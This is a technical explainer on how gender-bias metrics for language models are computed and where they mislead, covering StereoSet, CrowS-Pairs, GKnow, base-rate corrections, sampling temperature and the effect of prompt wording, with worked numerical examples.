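The nurse sentence fails this test because the probability outside the candidates is 0.40, while "she" leads by only 0.30. In the worst case, unlisted masculine words could reverse the order, although much of that 0.40 presumably belongs to words without gender, such as "it". If "she" had a probability of 0.60 and the other two candidates stayed at 0.10 each, "she" would lead by 0.50 with only 0.20 outside the candidates, so unlisted words could not reverse the order. Researchers can run this test only on raw probabilities.

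Increasing the sum is not always an improvement. Wiegreffe and colleagues increased it by listing the options in the prompt and adding worked examples. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. But accuracy fell substantially for some models trained only to predict the next word, including the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. In a bias test, listing the options also reveals that the subject is gender, as the doctor prompts do.

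### Words made of several tokens

Unlike "she" and "he", many StereoSet completions and gendered nouns consist of several tokens. The standard way to calculate the probability of such a word is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits "maidservant" into "maid" and "servant". If the model gives "maid" a probability of 0.01, and "servant" a probability of 0.5 after "maid", the whole word has a probability of 0.005. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) uses this product for masked models.

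Using only the first token's probability would be simpler, but it would give "maidservant" a probability of 0.01, which also includes every sentence in which the next word is "maid".

Multiplication favors shorter words, since an extra token can only lower the product. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks words by the geometric mean of those probabilities. The geometric mean for "maidservant" is about 0.07. If "butler" is a single token with a probability of 0.02, it scores higher than "maidservant" under multiplication but lower under averaging. Holtzman and colleagues describe averaging as the standard choice for multiple-choice questions because it tends to give better accuracy. But the results aren't word probabilities, so it makes little sense to add them up or compare them with P_exp for "she".

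*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that including a string of characters in the vocabulary as one token significantly raises the probability a model gives it, compared with having the tokenizer split it. The effect grew during training. Most of the experiments used small English models, but if the pattern holds more widely, a feminine word split into two tokens will tend to get less probability than a masculine word kept as one, for reasons unrelated to gender.

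Scores from masked models can be wrong in the other direction. Some tests hide one token at a time and leave the rest of the word visible. The model can easily guess "maid" when "servant" comes straight after the blank, so "maidservant" gets too high a score. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about Goan identity groups in English and Konkani, uses a method that also hides the later tokens of the same word.

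Veloso and Schütze define their measures for a single token, so the definitions don't show how they scored the longer StereoSet completions. This matters less for GKnow's own prompts, where the candidates are short, common words.

### Correcting for a word's base rate

A model may favour "he" in almost any sentence, so when it favours "he" after a particular occupation, the occupation may have had no effect. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) proposed a correction for this and tested it on BERT.

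They start with a template such as "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he" in the blank, $p_{he}$. Then they hide the occupation as well, which leaves "___ is a ___", and record the probability of "he" in the first blank, $q_{he}$. This is the base rate. They do the same for "she", and the log-probability bias score is

$$\log\frac{p_{he}}{q_{he}} - \log\frac{p_{she}}{q_{she}}$$

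A positive score means that the occupation raises the odds of "he" relative to "she", and a score of zero means that it leaves them unchanged. Suppose the base rates are 0.30 for "he" and 0.10 for "she":

| Occupation | "he" | "she" | Uncorrected odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 to 1 for "she" | −2.5 |
| programmer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 to 1 for "he" | 0 |

The score for "nurse" corresponds to a 12-fold change in the odds, from three to one in favour of "he" to four to one in favour of "she". The word's effect is therefore larger than the uncorrected odds of four to one. The word "programmer" does not change the odds.

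A corrected score of zero wouldn't help a woman who works as a programmer, since the model would still write "he" three times as often as "she". The corrected score measures what the model associates with the occupation. A developer who wants to know what users will see needs the uncorrected probability, which measures what the model is likely to write.

Kurita and colleagues found significant associations in all five categories of words they tested, including careers with men and family with women. The vector-based WEAT showed none in the same model. Kurita and colleagues also applied the score to job titles from the 1,000 best-paid entries in a Maryland county's salary records, and 88.5% of the titles leaned towards "he".

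Among the adjectives, about 80% of the positive traits and 79% of the negative ones leaned towards "he". BERT may associate most descriptions of people with men. But correcting for a general masculine tendency should remove a lean that appears almost regardless of the word. The base rate may therefore be too low, because the sentence with two blanks may underestimate how often BERT would use "he" in an ordinary sentence.

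Researchers still use Kurita and colleagues' method, as in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs*, but a left-to-right model can't process a blank in the middle of a sentence. Chen and colleagues use a control sentence instead. They calculate the log of the odds of feminine to masculine pronouns after a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." and subtract the same quantity for "Someone was walking down the street." Writing $p$ for the probabilities after the first sentence and $q$ for those after the control, the result is

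$$\log\frac{p_{she}}{p_{he}} - \log\frac{q_{she}}{q_{he}}$$

This is Kurita and colleagues' score with the sign reversed. Both scores are the same whether the probabilities are raw or renormalised, because the sums cancel.

On average across four base models, a stereotyped place or activity multiplied the odds of the matching pronoun by about 2.2 when the person took part in it (such as shopping at a cosmetics store) and by about 1.9 when the person only came across it (such as walking past the store). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the control sentences are an imperfect baseline, because even gender-neutral places shifted the odds slightly towards feminine words.

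Holtzman and colleagues had a similar difficulty with multiple-choice questions. They divided an answer's probability after the full question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "because". They used a phrase rather than no context because a model's estimates without any context varied wildly. Researchers can compare corrections for such questions by counting correct answers. For the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2% on a test of cause and effect, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. The nurse sentence has no correct answer, so researchers can't check a correction for it this way.

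P_exp and P_opp contain no correction for base rates, but a balanced dataset can partly make up for this. If half of the subjects are feminine and half are masculine, and all share the same base rates, the corrections for the two halves are equal and opposite, so applying them doesn't change the average log odds of the expected word over the opposite word. For averages of probabilities, this is only roughly true. The correction therefore matters most for individual words and for comparisons between the genders.

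### What the third word stands for

The third word is gender-neutral in GKnow, but in StereoSet it is unrelated to the sentence. Question-answering tests such as BBQ include an option like "unknown", which is correct when the text doesn't give the answer.

An increase in P_other can thus mean that the model is using more neutral wording, has become worse at English, or is declining to guess. Veloso and Schütze warn that P_other in particular should not be compared directly between StereoSet and GKnow.

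Even the first and third explanations can be hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues' "neutral" category for generated answers about a person's gender includes refusals, vague answers such as "a person", and answers that don't mention gender. They say an unbiased model should either abstain or consider all genders equally likely. In a test with three candidates, a model that always abstains has a P_exp of 0 and a P_other of 1. A model that splits its probability evenly between "she" and "he" has a P_exp of 0.5 and a P_other of 0. Both models meet the standard, so no single value of P_exp or P_other identifies an unbiased model.

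An increase in P_other can also lower P_exp without changing the lean. If the nurse sentence's raw probabilities became 0.20 for "she", 0.05 for "he" and 0.35 for "they", the renormalised P_exp would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, although "she" would still be four times as probable as "he".

A test needs an option that a competent model would reject in order to detect lost competence. StereoSet's unrelated word is such an option, and the dataset's language modelling score uses it. *AmchiBias* adapts that score to check whether a model with no apparent stereotypes has none or doesn't understand the language. GKnow has no such option, because its third word is supposed to be acceptable.

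### "They" and "person" as neutral words

Whether GKnow's third words are acceptable depends on the prompt. Of its 41 pronoun templates, 30 are tag questions, and most of those end in "isn't" or "doesn't". These verbs don't fit "they", which takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person. So a low probability for "they" may reflect grammar more than a preference for a binary pronoun, and an increase after "isn't" could mean worse grammar as much as more inclusive language.

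The tag questions that end in "didn't" don't have this problem, since "The nurse helped you, didn't they?" is ordinary English. The 11 templates like "The nurse laughed because" don't have it either, but in them "they" can be plural. In "The nurse laughed because they told a joke", for example, "they" may be the patients. The sentence then doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, and the model hasn't chosen a neutral pronoun for the nurse.

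"Person" is a worse fit because all four of GKnow's templates for gender words are direct questions about gender, and "person" doesn't answer "The gender of the nurse is?" An answer such as "unknown" or "either" would be neutral, but neither is among the candidates. Llama's P_other of 3.43% on stereotypical prompts combines "they" and "person", so it is poor evidence of the model's tendency to leave gender open.

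Translation offers some evidence of how models interpret "they", because French has different words for the singular and the plural. *FairTranslate* (2025) gave models English sentences in which "they" refers to one person with a particular occupation. Gemma2-2B, a small model, translated "they" as a plural about half the time when the occupation was close to the pronoun, and more than 80% of the time when a longer stretch of text separated them. Some of these errors may occur because the gender-neutral French singular, "iel", is a recent word. The errors also come from a different model doing translation, so they don't show how often "they" is plural when Llama predicts it. But they make it unsafe to assume that "they" is singular just because the sentence mentions only one person.

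The wording of the prompt also affects these probabilities. Gao and Kreiss varied prompts about people's physical attributes so that some looked more like a test or mentioned gender openly. For example, one prompt asked for the "word" that comes to mind on hearing an attribute, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun". In six instruction-tuned models, prompts that looked more like bias tests consistently made "they" more probable and "he" less probable. Averaged over prompts, about half of the three pronouns' combined probability moved from one pronoun to another in most of the models. A high P_other for "they" may therefore result from asking about gender, and the same model could use "they" much less in ordinary text.

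Factual sentences provide a rough control for the plural meaning of "they". After "The sister laughed because", "they" is more likely to refer to other people, since the sister's gender is known. If "they" is more probable after "The nurse laughed because", the difference may come from its singular use. Llama's P_other is higher on stereotypical prompts (3.43%) than on factual ones (1.33%). However, the expected word takes up more of the renormalised total on factual prompts, which lowers P_other regardless of the third word's meaning. A fair comparison would use the raw probability of "they" alone, on templates where it is grammatical.

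## Preference: how often the model ranks a word first

To calculate a preference share, a researcher checks which candidate word has the highest probability in each sentence and counts the results. %exp is the percentage of sentences in which the expected word comes first:

$$\%exp = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,P(e_j \mid s_j) > P(o_j \mid s_j)\ \text{and}\ P(e_j \mid s_j) > P(t_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

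$o_j$ and $t_j$ are the opposite and third words for sentence $s_j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. %opp and %other are the percentages of sentences in which the opposite word and the third word, respectively, come first, so the three percentages add up to 100 unless there are ties.

P_exp averages probabilities, while %exp averages yes-or-no answers. If the other two candidates each have a probability of 0.10, the nurse sentence counts as one in %exp whether "she" has a probability of 0.11, 0.40 or 0.80. If "she" had 0.09, the sentence would count as zero.

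Renormalising multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, so it changes neither their order nor the preference shares. But the top candidate is not always the word the model would write. On GKnow's prompts that ask for a gender word, Llama's raw probability for the expected word averages only 0.08 after feminine stereotypes. In many of those sentences, a word outside the list is probably more likely than any candidate, but the sentence still counts as a preference.

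### StereoSet's three scores

StereoSet's scores also count yes-or-no answers, but they compare the options two at a time. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option, whether stereotypical or anti-stereotypical, to the unrelated one. Nadeem and colleagues set the ideal ss at 50 and the ideal lms at 100. They calculate both scores for each target term, such as "girl", and then average over the terms.

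They combine the two into the idealized CAT score, or ICAT (CAT stands for Context Association Test):

$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

The formula is designed so that an ideal model scores 100, a model that always picks the stereotype or always picks its reverse scores 0, and a model that picks at random scores 50. A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72.

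Many other formulas meet the same conditions. Squaring the fraction, for example, would leave the scores of all three reference models unchanged but lower the score in the example from 72 to 58. The weight given to stereotyping relative to language ability is therefore a choice. Under the published formula, a model with an lms of 80 and no stereotypical lean gets the same score as a model with a perfect lms and an ss of 60.

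Nadeem and colleagues interpret an ss of 50 to mean either that the model prefers neither kind of option or that it prefers an equal number of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. These describe very different models, but counting preferences gives both the same score.

### CrowS-Pairs and pseudo-log-likelihood

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) compares whole sentences. It has 1,508 pairs, 262 of them about gender, and the two sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify a group. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second replaces "female" with "male". The metric is the percentage of pairs in which a masked model scores the more stereotypical sentence higher, and the ideal is 50%.

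A masked model gives no direct probability for a whole sentence. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. To compute it, a program hides one word at a time, records the logarithm of the probability the model gives that word, and adds up the results. The sum is not a true log probability, because each prediction uses all the other words in the sentence, including later ones.

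Nangia and colleagues changed this procedure to hide only the words the two sentences share. The word "female" or "male" stays visible and adds nothing to the sum. Otherwise, a sentence about John could score higher than one about Shaniqua simply because "John" is more common in the training text.

StereoSet's single-sentence test asks how probable the differing word is, given the rest of the sentence. CrowS-Pairs asks how probable the rest is, given the differing words. For true probabilities, Bayes' rule connects the two. Writing $U$ for the shared words and $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the two groups,

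$$\frac{P(U \mid M_1)}{P(U \mid M_2)} = \frac{P(M_1 \mid U)}{P(M_2 \mid U)} \div \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The division removes the base rate, much as Kurita and colleagues' correction does. With pseudo-log-likelihoods, this holds only approximately.

BERT preferred the stereotypical sentence in 60.5% of the pairs, RoBERTa in 64.1% and ALBERT in 67.0%. On the gender pairs, the figures were 58.0%, 57.3% and 64.9%. Nangia and colleagues also ran the metric on sentences from StereoSet and WinoBias, two years before Orgad and Belinkov argued for treating metric and dataset as separate choices. BERT scored 60.8% on StereoSet.

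Words split into several tokens, such as "maidservant", get inflated pseudo-log-likelihoods because the model can infer the hidden token from the visible ones. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) corrects this by also hiding the later tokens of the word. The paper also tests hiding the whole word at every step, but this seemed to penalise long words too much.

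BLiMP uses 67,000 sentence pairs to measure how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence. The revised scoring raised the result from 84.2% to 84.7% for the smaller BERT model and from 85.4% to 86.7% for the smaller RoBERTa model. Most preferences therefore stayed the same on this test, where the sentences in each pair are closely matched. The effect could be larger in a bias test that compares a common group name with a rare one.

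*AmchiBias*, one such test, has 313 pairs about groups in Goa. Tokenizers tend to split some of the groups' names, such as "Tarvotti" (seafarer), so it uses Kauf and Ivanova's scoring. But the formula it gives sums over every word in the sentence, including the group's name, which CrowS-Pairs deliberately left out of its scores. A rare name can therefore lower a sentence's score whatever the sentence says about the group.

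This may affect one of the main findings. In English, two models with good coverage of Indian languages showed 16 and 20 percentage points less bias about groups known only in Goa than about groups known across India. *AmchiBias* attributes the difference to what the models learned about each group in training. But low scores for rare names could produce the same pattern if the rare name is usually in the stereotypical sentence.

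The models' bias scores in Konkani were all close to the ideal of 50%, ranging from 49.2% to 53.4%. Two general multilingual models also had adapted language modelling scores near 50% (43.5% and 52.7%), so they could hardly tell sense from nonsense in Konkani. IndicBERT-v2, which had Konkani in its training data, could tell them apart, scoring 91.4% on language modelling, and its bias score was still 49.2%.

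### Two models that the averages misdescribe

Two invented models show what can produce such figures. Each completes the same 100 sentences, and for simplicity each sentence has only two candidates, the expected word and the opposite word.

| | Probability of the expected word | P_exp | %exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 in all 100 sentences | 0.51 | 100 |
| Model B | 0.99 in 50 sentences, 0.01 in the other 50 | 0.50 | 50 |

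Model A gives the two words almost equal probabilities, but its %exp is the maximum possible. Under StereoSet's rules, its stereotype score would be 100 and its ICAT 0, the same as for a model that gives every stereotype a probability of 0.99. %exp does not measure the size of a preference. *AmchiBias* acknowledges that a pair whose scores differ by 0.001 counts as much as a pair whose scores differ by 10.

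P_exp describes model A much better, but it doesn't show that the small lean has the same direction in every sentence. A P_exp of 0.51 could also come from a model that leans strongly towards the stereotype in 51 of 100 sentences and strongly against it in the other 49.

A preference share can also change abruptly. If model A's probability for the expected word fell from 0.51 to 0.49 in every sentence, P_exp would fall by two percentage points and %exp would fall from 100 to 0.

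Something similar happens to real models. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models' answers before and after several kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. When a model was uncertain, its answers changed 10% to 20% of the time, while confident answers rarely changed. On two tests, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The switches in the two directions roughly cancelled out.

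Model B gets the supposedly ideal score of 50 on both measures, although it is almost certain about gender in every sentence, because its errors cancel in the average. One such model gives "he" a probability of 0.99 after every subject, where half the subjects are stereotypically masculine and half feminine. This is an extreme version of the masculine default. Splitting the results by the subjects' stereotypical gender would reveal the bias, because %exp would be 100 for the masculine subjects and 0 for the feminine ones.

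IndicBERT-v2's bias score of 49.2% in Konkani is partly the result of opposite preferences cancelling out. The model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 65.5% of the pairs about occupations but in only 33.3% of the pairs about language groups, and both results differ significantly from 50%. *AmchiBias* interprets the overall score as an absence of Goan cultural knowledge, but these two results suggest that the model does have associations with some groups.

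*Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (Liu, 2024) criticises yes-or-no counting with a related example. In half of the pairs, the stereotypical sentence scores slightly higher than its counterpart, and in the other half it scores much lower. The count gives 50, although the model leans against the stereotype overall. Averaging the scores would reveal this imbalance but would miss model B's strong preferences, because they are equally large in both directions.

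Liu's solution is to fit one bell curve to the scores of the stereotypical sentences and another to those of the anti-stereotypical sentences, then measure how far apart the curves are. This also fails for Model B, which gives half of its stereotypical options a probability of 0.99 and half 0.01, and does the same for its anti-stereotypical options. The two curves are identical, so Liu's overall score, the JSS, is a perfect 100. The comparison ignores which scores belong to the same sentence.

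Liu also proposes a bias score, the KLS, which compares the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the stereotypical curve to the anti-stereotypical one with the divergence in the opposite direction. The two can differ, and a KLS of 50, meaning they are equal, is supposed to indicate no bias. But two bell curves of the same width have equal divergences in both directions however far apart they are, so a model that scored every stereotype far above its reverse could still get a 50.

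Nangia and colleagues have a simpler check. For each pair, they calculate a confidence value from the ratio of the two sentences' scores, which is zero when the scores are equal. They say an unbiased model should have a preference share of 50% and confidence values concentrated around zero. Model B would meet the first condition but not the second. Of their three models, ALBERT had both the highest preference share and the widest spread of confidence values. Model B's average gap between the two words in each sentence, ignoring direction, is 0.98, which would also show that it is biased.

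### Temperature connects the two measures

Neither P_exp nor %exp is the correct description of model A in general, because what users see depends on how the program picks words. Most programs have a setting for this, the temperature $T$. The program divides every score by $T$ before it applies the softmax function, which is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

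$$P_T(w) = \frac{P(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v P(v)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, a word appears as often as its probability indicates. At lower temperatures, probable words become more probable. With two candidates at 0.60 and 0.40, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers, and the more probable word gets 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. A temperature of 0.2 raises them to the fifth power, which gives 0.88. Because dividing by zero is impossible, programs set to a temperature of 0 pick the most probable word every time.

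| Probability of the top word at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.2 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (model A) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.80 ("she" against "he" in the nurse sentence) | 0.94 | 0.999 | 1 |

When the model can choose between only two words, P_exp is the share of texts with the expected word at a temperature of 1, and %exp is the share at a temperature of 0. A company that runs model A at a temperature of 0 would publish the stereotype every time. The stereotype would appear in only 55% of texts at a temperature of 0.2 and in 51% at a temperature of 1.

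A real model assigns probabilities to its whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 0, the program picks the most probable token, which may not be a candidate. A low temperature can also make the candidates very rare in the text if another word is more probable. Therefore, %exp predicts what the model writes at temperature 0 only in sentences where the most probable token is a candidate.

### Estimating probabilities from samples

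If a researcher can't read a model's probabilities, counting words in repeated completions at a temperature of 1 gives an estimate. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such a count, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

for a word with probability $p$ and $N$ samples. For 30 samples and a probability near 50%, it is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes about 280 samples.

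A few samples per sentence are enough to estimate an average over many sentences. With 30 samples for each of 100 sentences, the sampling error of P_exp is less than one point. Preferences are much harder to estimate. If a researcher treats the more frequent word among 30 samples as model A's preference, the expected word is more frequent about 47% of the time, the opposite word is more frequent about 39% of the time, and the rest are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a %exp of about 54 for a model whose true value is 100. Running the model once at a temperature of 0 avoids this problem, if the service allows it.

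Researchers can download Llama and Olmo and read all their probabilities. Commercial services return only what the company chooses, usually as logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities. By late 2026, many of the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not return logprobs.

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. GPT-5.1 does return logprobs when the user turns reasoning off, according to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still let the user turn reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The vendor EvoLink lists logprobs and temperature among the settings that GPT-6 Astra rejects.

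*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A year later, J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the two newer models did not. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return logprobs.

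**Anthropic.** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that when developers use Claude models through OpenAI's software, the service ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty. Claude 4.7 and later models also return an error for any temperature below 1, so a researcher can't find the top word by setting the temperature to 0.

Sampling from Claude can still be used to estimate probabilities, because a temperature of 1 is the right setting for that. The models also require a setting called top_p to stay at 0.99, which removes roughly the least likely 1% of the probability at each step. This has little effect on "she" and "he", but it can keep a rare third word from appearing in the samples.

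Reasoning, which is on by default in Claude 5 models, is a bigger obstacle. If a model reasons before it completes a sentence about a nurse, the count of "she" in its answers measures the result of the whole process and no longer estimates the probability of "she" directly after the prompt, which P_exp and %exp use.

### The shares for Llama and Olmo

With open models, Veloso and Schütze could calculate the preference shares directly. These are the results before any intervention, in percent, with P_exp for comparison:

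| Model | Sentences | %exp | %opp | %other | P_exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | GKnow, stereotypical | 78.75 | 21.25 | 0.00 | 67.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | GKnow, factual | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | StereoSet | 65.38 | 20.19 | 14.42 | 65.26 |
| Olmo-7b | GKnow, stereotypical | 77.50 | 16.25 | 6.25 | 63.66 |
| Olmo-7b | GKnow, factual | 98.90 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 90.07 |
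| Olmo-7b | StereoSet | 68.27 | 19.23 | 12.50 | 65.55 |

On GKnow's prompts, %exp is 8 to 14 points higher than P_exp. This happens when a model favours the same kind of word in most sentences without giving it a probability close to 100%. Model A is an extreme example. Llama never ranks the neutral word first on stereotypical prompts, although it gives that word an average of 3.43% of the renormalised probability. A %other of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model never uses neutral words, because "they" could have a probability of almost 50% in every sentence and still never come first.

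Llama's %exp and P_exp on StereoSet are nearly identical only by coincidence. The unrelated word ranks first in 15 of the 104 items (14.42%), while its average probability is 8.48%. If the probabilities are renormalised, those of the unrelated words sum to about 8.8 across the 104 items. Even if the 15 top-ranked words accounted for that entire sum, they would average only 0.59 each, so the model is far from certain in most of the items where it ranks an unrelated word first.

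The stereotypical percentages on GKnow are all multiples of 1.25, as they would be for a set of 80 items. This fits the test set's design, which has at most 20 items per subset, since two kinds of prediction (pronouns and gender words) and two genders would give four subsets. If the set has 80 items, Llama chose the expected word 63 times and the opposite word 17 times.

Llama's lead over Olmo is one item out of 80. The standard error of Llama's 78.75% is about 4.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 88%. This calculation treats the items as independent, but many share a template, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

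Veloso and Schütze don't report separate shares for feminine and masculine subjects. If all 17 opposite choices were masculine words after the 40 feminine subjects, Llama would follow the stereotype for every masculine subject but only 57.5% of the feminine ones, which would fit the masculine lean in its raw pronoun probabilities. A nearly even split of the 17 choices between feminine and masculine subjects would give the same overall share of 78.75%.

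### An approximate ICAT score

Veloso and Schütze note that their measures can be used to calculate StereoSet's ICAT score. The preference shares allow a rough version for Llama. A meaningful word comes first in 65.38% + 20.19% = 85.57% of the items, which can stand in for the language modelling score. Among those items, the stereotypical word wins 65.38/85.57 = 76.4% of the time, which can stand in for the stereotype score. The result is

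$$85.57 \times \frac{100 - 76.4}{50} \approx 40$$

This shortcut always equals twice the smaller of %exp and %opp, here 2 × 20.19.

The original score cannot be calculated exactly from the shares because its stereotype score covers all 104 items, including the 15 in which the model ranks the unrelated word first. The shares don't show whether the stereotypical word ranks above the anti-stereotypical one in those 15 items, so the true stereotype score is between 65.4 and 79.8.

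The language modelling score compares each meaningful word with the unrelated one. If the model ranks the stereotype first, the unrelated word second and the anti-stereotype last, it gets one of the two comparisons wrong, but the shortcut counts the item as a complete success. The true score is between 42.8 and 85.6, depending on how many such items there are.

Combining the extremes gives an ICAT from 17 to 59, even before averaging over target terms. The value of 40 is only a rough guide and shouldn't be compared with published ICAT scores. Someone with the model's probabilities for each item could calculate the exact score.

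### Gao and Kreiss's comparison of choices and probabilities

Gao and Kreiss tested whether changing a prompt's wording affects choices and probabilities differently. They used six open instruction-tuned models: Phi-3-small, Mistral-small, Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-13B, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Every prompt mentions a person's physical attribute, such as long hair, a moustache or being bald, and they looked at which pronoun the model used for that person.

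There were four types of task:

- **Completion:** the model continues a text such as "There is a person with long hair."
- **Association:** it gives the word that comes to mind when it hears the attribute.
- **Multiple choice:** it picks the next word from a list.
- **Sentence completion:** it picks one of several continuations.

Gao and Kreiss varied whether the prompt contains an instruction, such as "Complete the following description", and whether it mentions gender, for example by adding "while inferring the described person's gender". The prompts range from those with neither, which look most like ordinary text, to those with both, which look most like a bias test. Only 11 of the 16 combinations of task and wording exist, because the tasks with a list of options always need an instruction and the completion task has no version that mentions gender without an instruction.

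They measured pronoun use with token probabilities and with the proportion of choices (how often each pronoun appears in ten generated answers). To compare two wordings, they added up the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and divided by two. If "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and "they" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift is 0.3. The scale runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete switch of pronouns.

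Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, with average shifts of around 0.6 in most models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where adding an instruction had the larger effect.

The proportion of choices shifted more than the token probabilities in all three tasks that Gao and Kreiss could compare. They explain that a small change in probability can flip which word ranks first. If "he" and "they" go from 0.55 and 0.45 to the reverse, each probability shifts by 0.10, but at a temperature of 0 the model goes from always choosing "he" to always choosing "they", so the proportion shifts by 1. Gao and Kreiss generated text with each model's default settings, and any temperature between 0 and 1 would produce a milder form of the same effect.

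Chance probably contributes as well. A model that is evenly split between two pronouns will rarely produce the same count in two sets of ten answers. At a temperature of 1, the expected difference is about 0.18 even if the wording has no effect. Because the measure uses absolute changes, these differences accumulate rather than cancel out. Token probabilities don't have this noise, so some of the extra movement in the choices may come from the small number of answers.

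Gao and Kreiss excluded a combination from the comparison when more than 60% of a model's answers had no pronoun, which removed between two and five of the 11 combinations for each model. The association prompts without an instruction failed in all six models, and the comparison between the two metrics does not include the association task. In such cases, a researcher can still read token probabilities, such as the probability of "he", even when the model writes something else.

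Preferences shifted away from "he" and towards "they" consistently across the models, with the change for "she" in between. In a statistical model of all the results, the change was 0.25 higher for "they" than for "he", and 0.11 higher for "she" than for "he". Gao and Kreiss also checked whether the models used "they" only to postpone naming a gender, as in "They are a woman". This happened in 1.5% of the answers that began with "they".

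The multiple-choice task may exaggerate the move towards "they". In the prompts printed in the appendix, the options are "He", "The", "That", "Rabbit" and "She" when gender isn't mentioned, but "They" replaces "She" when it is. If the models received these lists as printed, some would have switched to "they" because it was newly available. This can't explain the results for the completion task, which has no list.

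Gao and Kreiss considered whether the models recognise that someone is testing them, but they don't claim this. In the training data, text that looks like a bias test may contain different pronouns from other text, and a model that imitates both kinds would behave the same way as one that recognises a test.

They also added a few words to the prompts of two existing bias tests. In one of these, P-AT, a model chooses between two gendered answers, such as whether women or men prefer studying a subject. Putting "Gender Bias Test:" in front of the prompts lowered the bias score of the Flan-T5-xl model from 0.85 to 0.24 on one set of questions. For Flan-T5-large, the score went from 0.42 to −0.10, reversing the direction of the measured bias.

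## The gap between two probabilities and what it says about neutrality

The prediction gap, Δ, is the average difference between the probabilities of the masculine and the feminine word. In the nurse sentence, where "she" has a probability of 0.40 and "he" has 0.10, the difference is 0.30.

Veloso and Schütze describe Δ in words but give no formula. Orgad and Belinkov define a prediction gap as a comparison of raw probabilities "or some function of them". Both descriptions allow several calculations, and the same model can look neutral under one and extremely biased under another.

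### Signed and absolute gaps

Write $m_j$ and $f_j$ for the probabilities of the masculine and the feminine word in sentence $s_j$. A signed gap keeps the direction of each difference, and an absolute gap drops it:

$$\Delta_{signed} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (m_j - f_j) \qquad \Delta_{abs} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |m_j - f_j|$$

The nurse sentence contributes −0.30 to the signed gap. If a sentence about a pilot has the opposite probabilities, it contributes +0.30, and the average of the two is zero even though the model followed the stereotype both times. The average absolute gap is 0.30.

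A signed gap subtracts the probability of the opposite word from that of the expected word, so its average is P_exp − P_opp. Model B, which gives the expected word a probability of 0.99 in half the sentences and 0.01 in the other half, has an average signed gap of 0 and an average absolute gap of 0.98.

The table shows three invented models that assign 99% probability to one pronoun in every sentence. Half of the subjects are stereotypically feminine and half are stereotypically masculine.

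| Word with a probability of 0.99 | Masculine − feminine | Expected − opposite | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected word after every subject | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "he" after every subject | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| The expected word after half the subjects of each gender | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The models in the last two rows are both versions of model B. Each signed gap misses one kind of bias completely, and both miss the model in the last row. The absolute gap detects all three because differences can't cancel out, but it doesn't distinguish a stereotype from a masculine default, so a researcher who wants to know which one a model has also needs the signed gaps.

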